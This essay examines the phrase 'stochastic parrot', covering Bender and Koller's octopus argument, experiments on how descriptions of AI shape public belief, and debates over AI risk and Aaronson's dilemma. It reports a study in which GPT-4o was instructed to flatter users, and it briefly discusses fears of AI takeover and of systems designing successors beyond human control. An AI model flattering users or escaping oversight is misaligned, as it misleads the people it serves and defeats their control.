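### The octopus on the cable

None of these experiments settles whether a model's words are about anything. The 2021 paper took its claim that they aren't from an article that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Weil, who profiled Bender for *New York* magazine, describes the aim of that article as illustrating what large language models can and cannot do. Step by step, the argument is:

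1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to convey.
2. Those intents are about something outside language, such as a coconut.
3. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.
4. Text contains only expressions, so a model trained on text alone never receives an i.
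5. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
6. So a model trained on text alone cannot learn to understand.

The octopus thought experiment is meant to make the fifth step plausible. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

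The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but "Cool idea, great job!" may be enough, because A will read sense into the reply. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus has no idea, and A is unlikely to survive. In slides for the talk *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2025) sums up the lesson: the learner has access only to form, so "all that is learned is patterns in form".

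This was a poor prediction of what models would fail to do, since any current chatbot will offer sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that a chatbot has read thousands of pages about bears, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting. But they also made a firmer claim in an appendix, that simple sums such as "Three plus five equals" were beyond GPT-2 and, they argued, beyond any pure language model. The same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had no post-training, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when given a few examples.

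The argument could still hold despite those failures, since it is about understanding, not performance. The pseudonymous blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, points out that it rests on a specific claim about what meaning is, and calls it irrelevant even if true. This is right about ability, because if a program can add without access to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, it doesn't need that access to add.

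Another objection is to the first two steps. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, most words get their meaning from their relations to other words. To use "justice" correctly, a model must have learned how the word connects with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. Some expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing in the world, yet people understand them.

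Relations among words can carry a surprising amount of information about the world. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, which had learned from text alone. *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, Underwood's response to the parrots paper, treats language models as models of culture, so their text is about something even if it isn't about the physical world. Salvaggio similarly writes that a model refers to the way we speak.

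But Mańczak said that most words can be defined by other words, not all. He thought that some have to be taken as self-evident, like axioms in mathematics, or the definitions would be circular. "Coconut" and "rope" are closer to being self-evident than "justice" is. Borchmann replies that nobody asks a calculator what "1 + 2" truly means before relying on it. That works for arithmetic, which is entirely about rules, but it is less convincing for a coconut, which has a weight and a shape whether or not anyone has written about them. In an essay on a Wellesley College website, Mawhorter makes a similar distinction using an imaginary cybernetic parrot. He thinks it can have a real conversation about food, because it and its owner have the same things in mind, but when it talks about investments he grants only that it is convincing.

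Human learners don't settle the matter. Bender notes in lecture slides that babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need interaction. This shows what babies need, but a language model is a very different learner. On the other side, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2021 that no single sense is necessary for concepts, and cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Bender calls this comparison dehumanizing because it likens people, on account of their disability, to something that is plainly not human. In Bender (2026), another set of slides, she reports finding the comparison again in a comment in *Nature*. The comparison also fails because Keller had the link between word and thing that is in question, since she connected the word "water" with water running over her hand.

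Many models now take in images as well as text, and Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't cover them. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from training data that included more than language, to the extent that the data captured what speakers intended. A model that can find a coconut in a photograph has at least part of the connection between words and things that the octopus in their thought experiment lacked.

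A model that receives images may not use them, however, so grounding is a matter of degree. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues showed leading models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count. The models were right only 17 percent of the time on average. They usually gave the normal number for the object, answering from what they had learned about such objects rather than from the picture.

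### Nobody there to mean it

Bender uses a short exchange to show how much of communication lies outside the words. A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. B answers, "Yes." When A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, B replies, "I didn't say that." Both know what B's answer literally means, but they disagree about what he meant to imply. They can argue about that because B is there to accept or deny the implication.

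Salvaggio thinks that a chatbot's text carries the intent of the company that built it, and that its message is more or less an altered version of what the user typed. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that a model can't have communicative intent because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio anticipates the easy objection that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that, and replies that the data preserve the form of sharing a thought but not the intent behind it.

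The analogy is good, but it assumes the answer. We know that a dog can't be Catholic because we know what being Catholic involves. People disagree about what intent involves, and no experiment will decide which definition is right. If intent means choosing words now to bring about something later, the planned rhyme is a small example, and an agent that writes to a colleague's agent to obtain a missing file is a larger one. If it means wanting to be understood, or being answerable for what one has said, neither example comes close to qualifying.

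Accountability at least has practical consequences. A reader misled by a person can demand an explanation or correction from the writer, but a reader misled by a chatbot has to go to the company. That remains true however capable the chatbot becomes, so proofs and benchmark scores can't refute this part of the 2021 argument. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict what a chatbot will be unable to do.

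### Description or hypothesis?

Some people defend the phrase by denying that it was ever a hypothesis that experiments could refute. *In defense of stochastic parrots* treats it as an accurate description of a statistical method, and explains "stochastic" with a poker hand. Any single deal is random, but over many deals the hands follow a definite distribution. Mitchell says the phrase was meant to name an error people make when they meet human-like output. She writes that they make assumptions about what produced it, using words such as "thought" and "understanding" that were developed for other things. Because they associate fluent language with intelligence, they conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent.

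In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) criticize both people who use "stochastic parrot" only to counter hype and people who think better models should change the critique. They care about "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They argue that the phrase, used with mechanistic precision, specifies what people give up when they hand cognitive work to a machine.

Mitchell is right that fluency alone is poor evidence of intelligence. But a bad inference can still have a true conclusion, and somebody who infers intelligence from a new proof is relying on more than fluency. Even Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot", uses the phrase as more than a description. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that in a lecture called "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot", she said that when a model's output is correct,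 "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives a stock answer at random.

Taken literally, the claim that language models are right only by chance is testable, and it is false. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right and has less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of getting 75 or more, yet chatbots regularly do that well on professional exams. Bender may have meant only that nothing in a language model aims at the truth. That claim is easier to defend, though training that rewards models for correct answers has weakened it. But her advice not to ask language models for answers depends on the literal claim, because a system that doesn't aim at the truth could still be right nearly every time.

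Opponents of the phrase complain about this kind of shift. They argue that because nobody fixed the phrase's meaning, defenders can keep using it whatever the evidence shows. When shown a new theorem, defenders answer that the phrase was about meaning rather than copying, and when shown a model that recognises photographs, they answer that it was about intent or accountability. Each answer may be a fair statement of what somebody meant, but if the criticism is treated as equally strong each time, no result can count against it. The ambiguity also lets people who disagree sound united, since a linguist who thinks that text can't supply meaning and an investor who thinks that chatbots are useless can both say "stochastic parrot".

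Part of the complaint is unfair to Bender, Mitchell and their coauthors, who can't control how other people use their phrase. *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* blames the phrase's popularity, which "has eaten the substance within", though its author had first welcomed the phrase as a good name for text without intention. Opponents make the same shift in reverse when they disprove copying and then claim that the machine understands. Zimmerman and colleagues avoid this by saying which version of the claim they tested and setting the phrase aside. Anyone who wants to use the phrase as a technical claim could also say which version they mean.

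| Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It copies its training text | Models can recite long stretches of famous books, but they have also proved new theorems | True of some output, false as a general account |
| It uses only surface statistics | Internal board states, planned rhymes and invented languages count against it, but unusual answers still cause more errors | False if "only" is meant; surface statistics remain a strong influence |
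| Its words lack grounding | Text supplies many relations among words, and many models also learn from images | Disputed for text-only models, too sweeping for models that take images |
| It has no communicative intent | Models can plan what they write, but there is no agreed test for intent | Open, and no guide to what a model can do |

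## Experiments on whether descriptions of AI change public beliefs

Critics and defenders of the phrase "stochastic parrot" both assume that it changes what people believe. Critics worry that it makes people underrate language models, while defenders hope it will stop people from overrating them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the phrase has any effect. Researchers have tested other descriptions of AI, such as "algorithm", "companion" and plain accounts of what a system does, and found mostly small effects. Some descriptions changed people's opinion of a system without changing how they used it.

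### What people believe to begin with

The effect of a description depends partly on what the listener thought before. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay based on the full data, gives these results:

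| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Only the answer about guessing words is correct, and regular users of AI chose it no more often (27 percent) than everyone else.

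"Next-word predictor" may sound like a put-down to an engineer, but it would tell most Americans something they didn't know. It would also be useful to the 45 percent who think chatbots look up answers in a database, because people who expect a stored answer have less reason to check it. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that this belief leads people to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't compare how much people with different beliefs trusted chatbots. The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

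Some people may also lack the words for what they believe. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, reports that people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots produce answers and fell back on words like "thinking" and "reading". So a person may say that a chatbot "thinks" for lack of a better word, without having a theory of machine minds.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that ChatGPT seemed to have written, they sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups. The largest groups compared AI to a tool or a brain (10 percent each), a search engine (9 percent) and an assistant (8 percent). Comparisons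 to a friend made up 2 percent, to a god 1 percent and to a thief half a percent. No group compared AI to parrots or autocomplete, although 4 percent of the answers described it as a mirror or imitator of people. One person did write that AI was "a computer predicting the next word" and had no understanding.

Cheng and colleagues scored the metaphors by computer. They judged whether "AI is a teacher" was human-like by having a language model compare the probabilities of "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". They scored warmth and competence by how close a metaphor was in meaning to words that people associate with those qualities. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34 percent more common and the average warmth score rose by 41 percent, while the competence score fell by 8 percent. The scoring is rough, since it rated "Shoddy thief" as warm, but the shift also appears in the groups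 themselves, where "friend" and "teacher" became more common and "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

During these months, the American Dialect Society picked "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year. While the phrase was spreading among people who write about AI, the public's metaphors for AI were becoming more human-like. The phrase may have slowed that shift, but it didn't reverse it.

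The metaphors people used also correlated with how much they trusted AI. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. But the attitude may come before the metaphor. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators, for example, probably distrusts AI before calling it a thief. To find out whether words change attitudes, researchers have to assign the words to people at random.

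### Changing the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effect of names alone, before the release of ChatGPT. They showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions, with no other information about it. The participants then rated the system on a five-point scale for qualities such as complexity, competence and likeness to a human.

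People found "artificial intelligence" more human-like than most of the other terms. They also found it more competent than "algorithm", "machine learning", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model", but not more competent than "computer" or "computer program". The choice of term explained 18 percent of the variation in perceived competence and 14 percent in perceived human-likeness, which are large effects for a small change in wording.

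The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Their answers differed greatly between tasks but not significantly between terms. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as "not a human". Alternatively, a name may affect people's general impression of a system but not their judgment of a specific task, such as reading X-rays, because they are thinking about the task.

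In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that, without human intervention, either assigned a factory worker to check a piece of machinery or used recordings to evaluate a call-centre worker's performance. On a seven-point scale, people overall trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence". Yet in the first experiment, "artificial intelligence" had sounded more competent than "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model".

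The ranking also depended on what the system did. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted term when the system evaluated Chris's work and the least trusted when it assigned him a task. Langer and colleagues had borrowed the two stories from an earlier study, which found that people trusted a human manager and an algorithm about equally to assign work. They replicated that result with "robot" and "computer program", but with the other four terms people trusted the manager more.

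Of the terms they tested, "sophisticated statistical model" is the closest to the complaint that a chatbot is "just statistics". It is a poor stand-in because "sophisticated" is a compliment. Bentham would have called the term a eulogistic name. No participant read about a "mere statistical model", which has much the same descriptive content but expresses the opposite judgement.

### Removing the human-like words

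Headlines often give people only a name, but advertisements and articles give them more information. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested short advertisements on 954 people. One of the researchers, Bender, has long argued against describing software in human terms.

One experiment used eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two kinds of drone, with two advertisements of under 80 words for each product. One advertisement used human-like language, such as saying that a product could "know", "decide" or "tell", and the other avoided it. Each participant saw the human-like advertisement for one product in a pair and the plain advertisement for its rival, with the versions assigned at random, and then chose between the two products.

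People chose the product with the human-like advertisement 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent, when asked which product they would trust for their own use. The share was also 51 percent when they were asked which product would give its users better output. Neither result differs reliably from an even split.

Some product types did show a preference. In the first round, the human-like advertisement won 57 percent of the choices between recommendation systems but only 43 percent of those between drones. The preference about drones vanished in the second round, when the researchers used a different kind of human-like wording for them. This is a reason not to make much of any one pair. With eight pairs and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

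1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The preference for human-like personal assistants is more convincing because it appeared in both rounds.

Participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither. In their comments, many described picking the lesser of two evils, and one chose a haulage system over a commuter vehicle because they would rather AI moved goods than people. So the experiment shows that human-like wording rarely decided which of two products people preferred, but not how much they trusted either one or what they thought the products could do.

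Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and a wider range of questions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

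Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, described in either human-like or plain terms. The human-like text on language models included the claim that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain text the claim was that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read the "Doomsday packet", the researchers' name for a set of articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

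Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of the size the researchers thought plausible. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can only fail to find an effect, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that any effect is negligible.

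The experiment compared the effects of the human-like and plain texts on 13 measures. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, including safety testing and the overall impact of AI, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers. It was inconclusive on the other five, including loss of control. The evidence for no effect is therefore weaker for language models alone than the combined result suggests.

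The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The evidence favoured no change in their views on AI replacing workers, and it was inconclusive about any change in their views on whether humans might lose control.

Hou and colleagues included this packet to check whether a single sitting could change opinions at all, and it could. But they compared these readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of a group that read something else. After reading pages of warnings, some readers may also have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

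Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style. If so, a dismissive label could still have an effect, because it often includes content. For example, "it predicts the next word" is a new claim to somebody who thinks that chatbots look up answers in a database. The plain texts in this experiment did not include such a claim or belittle the models. They left out the human-like words but still described the "runaway success" of large models and the mystery of how they work.

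### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied the content of the descriptions as well as the wording. They made three videos of under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data. The middle section of one video explained how the models produce text, another explained which tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own.

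In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of computing watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, rose from 4.47 to 5.00. Ratings of emotional capacities, a group that included intentions and free will, rose from 1.62 to 2.15, and those of bodily capacities stayed at the bottom of the scale. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

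The machine video, which explained in a few minutes how a language model produces text, did not lower the ratings. The emotion ratings could not have fallen much, since people who had watched no video already gave language models very low scores. But the cognitive ratings, which covered abilities such as reasoning and knowing, were above the middle of the scale and could have fallen a long way.

The machine video did make viewers like language models more. They rated their feelings towards the models at 4.98, against 4.48 for people who had seen no video, and were more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. So explaining how the models work need not belittle them, at least when the person explaining doesn't intend to. The companion video produced the highest ratings for mental capacities, but its viewers trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video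 did (4.31 against 4.77).

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people in August 2025. The companion video had much the same effect as before. On the five cognitive capacities that both surveys covered, people rated language models somewhat lower than in the first survey (5.22, down from 5.58), although the models had improved in the meantime.

This time the participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Theta's replies were right or wrong, and either consistent or self-contradictory. One contradictory reply first stated that visitors can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is completely banned.

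Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the videos. But the machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85 percent when Theta's reply was consistent to 62 percent when it was contradictory. Among those who had watched the machine video, it fell from 87 to 57 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected if they had ignored Theta and guessed.

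This is the best evidence so far that a mechanical description makes people more careful, but it covers only replies with a visible flaw. Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided, and they did not test whether the video helped anyone reject a reply that was consistent but wrong, the kind of fluent error the 2021 parrots paper warned about. Half of Theta's replies also contradicted themselves, far more than a user would normally see.

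Using Theta also weakened the companion video's effect. People who rated language models after working with Theta gave them lower cognitive scores (5.41) than people who had only watched the video (5.83). People who use a chatbot every day get far more evidence about it than eight questions provide, and may pay less attention to what other people call it.

### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

A warning label is more direct than a metaphor because it describes a fault and stays on the screen while the person uses the product. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Chatbots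 that flatter and agree like this are usually called "sycophantic".

One group saw no label. A second group read in a banner above the chat that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third group read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two flattery warnings compared with no label. Effects are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

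| Measure | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Even the largest effect is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means that a random person shown no label would trust the chatbot more than a random person shown the warning about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect.

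The warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change what they took from the conversation. Participants warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong still came away about as sure that they had been right. The paper's title slightly overstates this, because a small benefit is still possible. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15, and the plausible range for the stronger warning's effect on people's belief that they had been right runs from −0.20 to +0.02.

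Ibrahim and colleagues note that the warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. They cite earlier research in which flattery affected people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people accept such a warning in general but think it applies to somebody else.

If dismissive labels work similarly, a person might call a chatbot a stochastic parrot and still take its advice about a quarrel with a sister. Information about AI doesn't always make people more careful with it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not stop people from relying too much on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

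Some framings do affect behaviour. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool when researchers presented it as having values. This is surprising because values are a human trait, and the usual worry is that human-like descriptions increase reliance. One possible reason is that writers who think a tool has its own values wonder whether they share them.

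### What a test of "stochastic parrot" would need

The closest thing to a test of the word "stochastic" is an experiment by Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. Chatbots normally show one answer, which hides how much answers can vary between runs. The researchers gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a question and showed them GPT-4's answers in three ways: a single answer, ten answers, and another ten with the similarities highlighted in colour. Half saw the single answer first and half saw it last. The researchers expected that seeing the variation would make the model seem less human-like and lead people to adjust their trust.

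One question was a puzzle in which Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies in the researchers' example first named Keira, and at least five of those then contradicted themselves.

Seeing ten answers made no statistically significant difference to trust or to how human-like the model seemed, but with only 19 participants, a smaller effect would probably have been missed. The interviews are more informative, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same display. One participant asked who invented the light bulb, found the ten answers similar, and took this as a sign that the model was reliable. Another thought the differences between the answers showed how much the model knew. Swoopes and colleagues had hoped people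 would see a machine drawing from a probability distribution, but some saw the model as an expert.

A proper test of "stochastic parrot" would have to separate the effect of its description from the effect of its mockery. One group could read an article that describes a chatbot as "a program that predicts the next word". A second and a third could read the same article with "glorified autocomplete" or "stochastic parrot" instead, and a fourth could read it without any of these phrases. If the first two groups differed in their beliefs, the cause would be the tone, since their phrases describe roughly the same mechanism. No existing experiment makes this comparison. The videos and plain texts used so far were neutral or friendly, and the warnings were serious.

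Such an experiment should also measure beliefs about capability separately from trust. In the experiments with the term "artificial intelligence" and with the companion video, the description that made a system sound more capable, or more like a mind, did not make people trust it more. So if people trust a chatbot less after reading "stochastic parrot", that wouldn't show that they think it is less capable, because they might think it is just as capable but like it less.

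A fall in perceived capability also would not show that the label had misled anyone, because people might have been too impressed to begin with. Researchers would need to compare beliefs with results. Suppose participants predict how many of 20 tasks a chatbot will complete, and it then completes 14. If those who read the plain article predict 13 on average and those who read "stochastic parrot" predict 7, the phrase has made predictions less accurate. If the averages are 19 and 15, it has made them more accurate. The effect on accuracy could therefore depend on the chatbot and the audience.

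The effect of repetition is harder to study because researchers would have to expose people to different wording for months and keep asking what they believe. Nearly all the experiments described here measured the effect of one text, video or conversation within a single session, but people who follow AI news may have encountered "stochastic parrot" or "autocomplete" hundreds of times since 2021. Small effects might add up over time, as Hou and colleagues suggest, or people might stop noticing the words. They also hear competing descriptions from companies and from friends who use the products.

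The effect of a label probably also depends on who uses it. Participants in an online study are paid to read an anonymous text. Outside the study, people hear the label from someone they admire, dislike or are arguing with, and can infer from it which side the speaker is on. A programmer who uses an AI agent every day may hear "stochastic parrot" and think less of the speaker instead of the AI.

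## Whether dismissive labels make people underrate the risks

People disagree about whether the phrase "stochastic parrot" makes AI seem less dangerous than it is, and there is no experiment to settle the question. Some think that anyone who pictures a chatbot as a parrot will see no need to guard against it. Others answer that Bender and her coauthors coined the phrase as a warning.

### A harmless bird or a warning

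Kempt and Lavie (2026) make the first argument in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They accept that the parrot was a good comparison for early language models, but think it no longer fits newer ones. Newer models write out their working, then test and correct it, so they can gain information from their own words, which parrots can't do. Kempt and Lavie also point out that a model's speech can be fundamentally different from human speech without being worse.

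Kempt and Lavie expect the metaphor to have two bad effects on people who know little about the technology. These people might underestimate a model, which would make them more vulnerable to the risks of using it, and they might demand less regulation. Kempt and Lavie offer no data for either effect.

Whether a dismissive label makes people underrate a risk depends on whether the risk comes from the model's mistakes or from what it does well. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can give a toddler. If she thinks of it as a parrot, she will probably check the answer against the packet, so the label has made her safer. Now suppose a swindler has a chatbot write to her every day for a month as a lonely widower who needs a loan. If she assumes that no parrot could keep up such a correspondence, she will think a real person is writing, and the label has made her easier to defraud.

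People who fear that AI could wipe out humanity worry more about the second effect. Their argument assumes that AI can become extremely capable, so it does little to persuade someone who thinks AI barely works. They fear that people who dislike AI will start to deny its abilities and then stop pressing politicians to control it. The last step is doubtful, because people often want rules for things they consider badly made, such as safety standards for shoddy ladders.

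Gebru made the case for the phrase as a warning in an interview with The Markup. She credited Bender with the name and said that anyone who hears a parrot speak coherent sentences will probably be very impressed. She called generating coherent text at scale "alarming", because the text can repeat racist and sexist language from the training data and could intensify misinformation and radicalisation. One of her examples was a Facebook mistranslation that led to an arrest, and the software did not need to understand either language to cause that harm.

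The phrase "stochastic parrot" was a warning to people who were too impressed by fluent text. People who were never impressed may hear only that the machine is a parrot and miss the warning. The paper's title includes the word "dangers", but people repeat only "stochastic parrot".

### Aaronson's dilemma

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. When Aaronson discussed the letter on his blog, a commenter berated him for failing to see that GPT was a hoax with no true intelligence. Aaronson, in *Quips are what I’ve got*, replied that if the commenter was right, there was no reason to pause. His argument has four steps:

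1. Language models are mere stochastic parrots, and making them larger will not change that.
2. A mere parrot is unlikely ever to form a grounded plan to take over the world, or to help evil people form one.
3. Everyone will soon see that language models don't solve their problems, and the whole approach will be abandoned.
4. So a pause would only delay the moment when people find out.

In the comments, he put it more generally. Let R be the belief that language models produce only rubbish, and D the belief that they are dangerous enough to need regulating or banning. Aaronson held that nobody can reconcile R with D without a third belief, that most people are "complete morons" who need the government to protect them from a worthless scam. A commenter calling himself De Morgan, after the logician, objected that it was just as hard to believe that the models were a huge leap forward and also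 benign. Aaronson answered that he believed only that one or the other was true, and told the commenter to apply his namesake's law:

not (R and D) = (not R) or (not D)

The logic is correct, but it doesn't show that R and D conflict. One reader mentioned fake articles in search results and scammers who imitate voices with AI, and said people don't have to be morons to be harmed by either. Another, Seth Finkelstein, thought Aaronson was treating "dangerous" as if it only meant Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

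Aaronson was also wrong about the best-known sceptics when he wrote that sceptics of language models had urged a pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Bender mocked the pause letter for claiming that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive". On 31 March she, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the 2021 paper's four listed authors, published a joint statement criticising the letter.

They had a particular reason to object. The letter's first footnote cited their paper to support its opening statement that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that a citation meant only that the people cited endorsed that one sentence. This was a poor defence, since they rejected that sentence's description of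 AI.

The four authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real. Aaronson was working on watermarks for chatbots that year, so he supported the same safeguard even though he disagreed with them about what the machines were.

But they thought that the talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from what companies were already doing. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the three dangers they named. The first is that companies exploit workers and take enormous amounts of data to make products that enrich a few. The second is that synthetic media spreads, reproducing oppression and making information less reliable. The third is that power becomes concentrated in a few hands, which increases inequality. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they add that exaggerating what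 AI systems can do "misattributes agency", because the builders are accountable. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

This answers the general form of the dilemma well. None of the three dangers requires a model to understand anything, and only synthetic media has to fool people to do much of its harm. If a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's pictures without asking her, she may lose commissions to it even if she has never overrated it. A person can therefore consistently call language models parrots and want strict rules for the companies that sell them.

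The statement doesn't try to answer the narrower form, about plans to take over the world. Its authors agree with Aaronson that a parrot poses no such threat. They go further and call powerful digital minds "imaginary", but exploitation by companies today is not evidence about what AI will be able to do later. If AI becomes that powerful, people who relied on the word "imaginary" will have prepared for only some of the dangers.

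In the third step of his argument, Aaronson predicted that developers would abandon language models if the models were useless, and developers have not done so. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 staff from rival AI companies signed a statement on the opposite concern. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, and singled out systems that might design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their concern makes sense only if AI can be very good at research, so a reader who thinks language models can only copy will dismiss it.

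### Does danger require understanding?

The general form of Aaronson's dilemma depends on the unstated premise that a system must understand what it is doing to cause serious harm. A computer virus is a counterexample. It inserts copies of itself into other programs and runs again when somebody opens them. If each copy makes another every hour, one copy becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, in twenty hours. A virus can wipe a hospital's records even though nothing in it represents a hospital or a patient, so saying that it is "just copying itself" wouldn't reassure anyone.

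A virus can be dangerous without understanding anything, but it still has to be good at copying itself, so it isn't an example of danger without capability. It also gives little support to the fear of a takeover. A simple virus stops spreading through a security hole once engineers close it, whereas people who fear a takeover imagine a system that would look for another way in.

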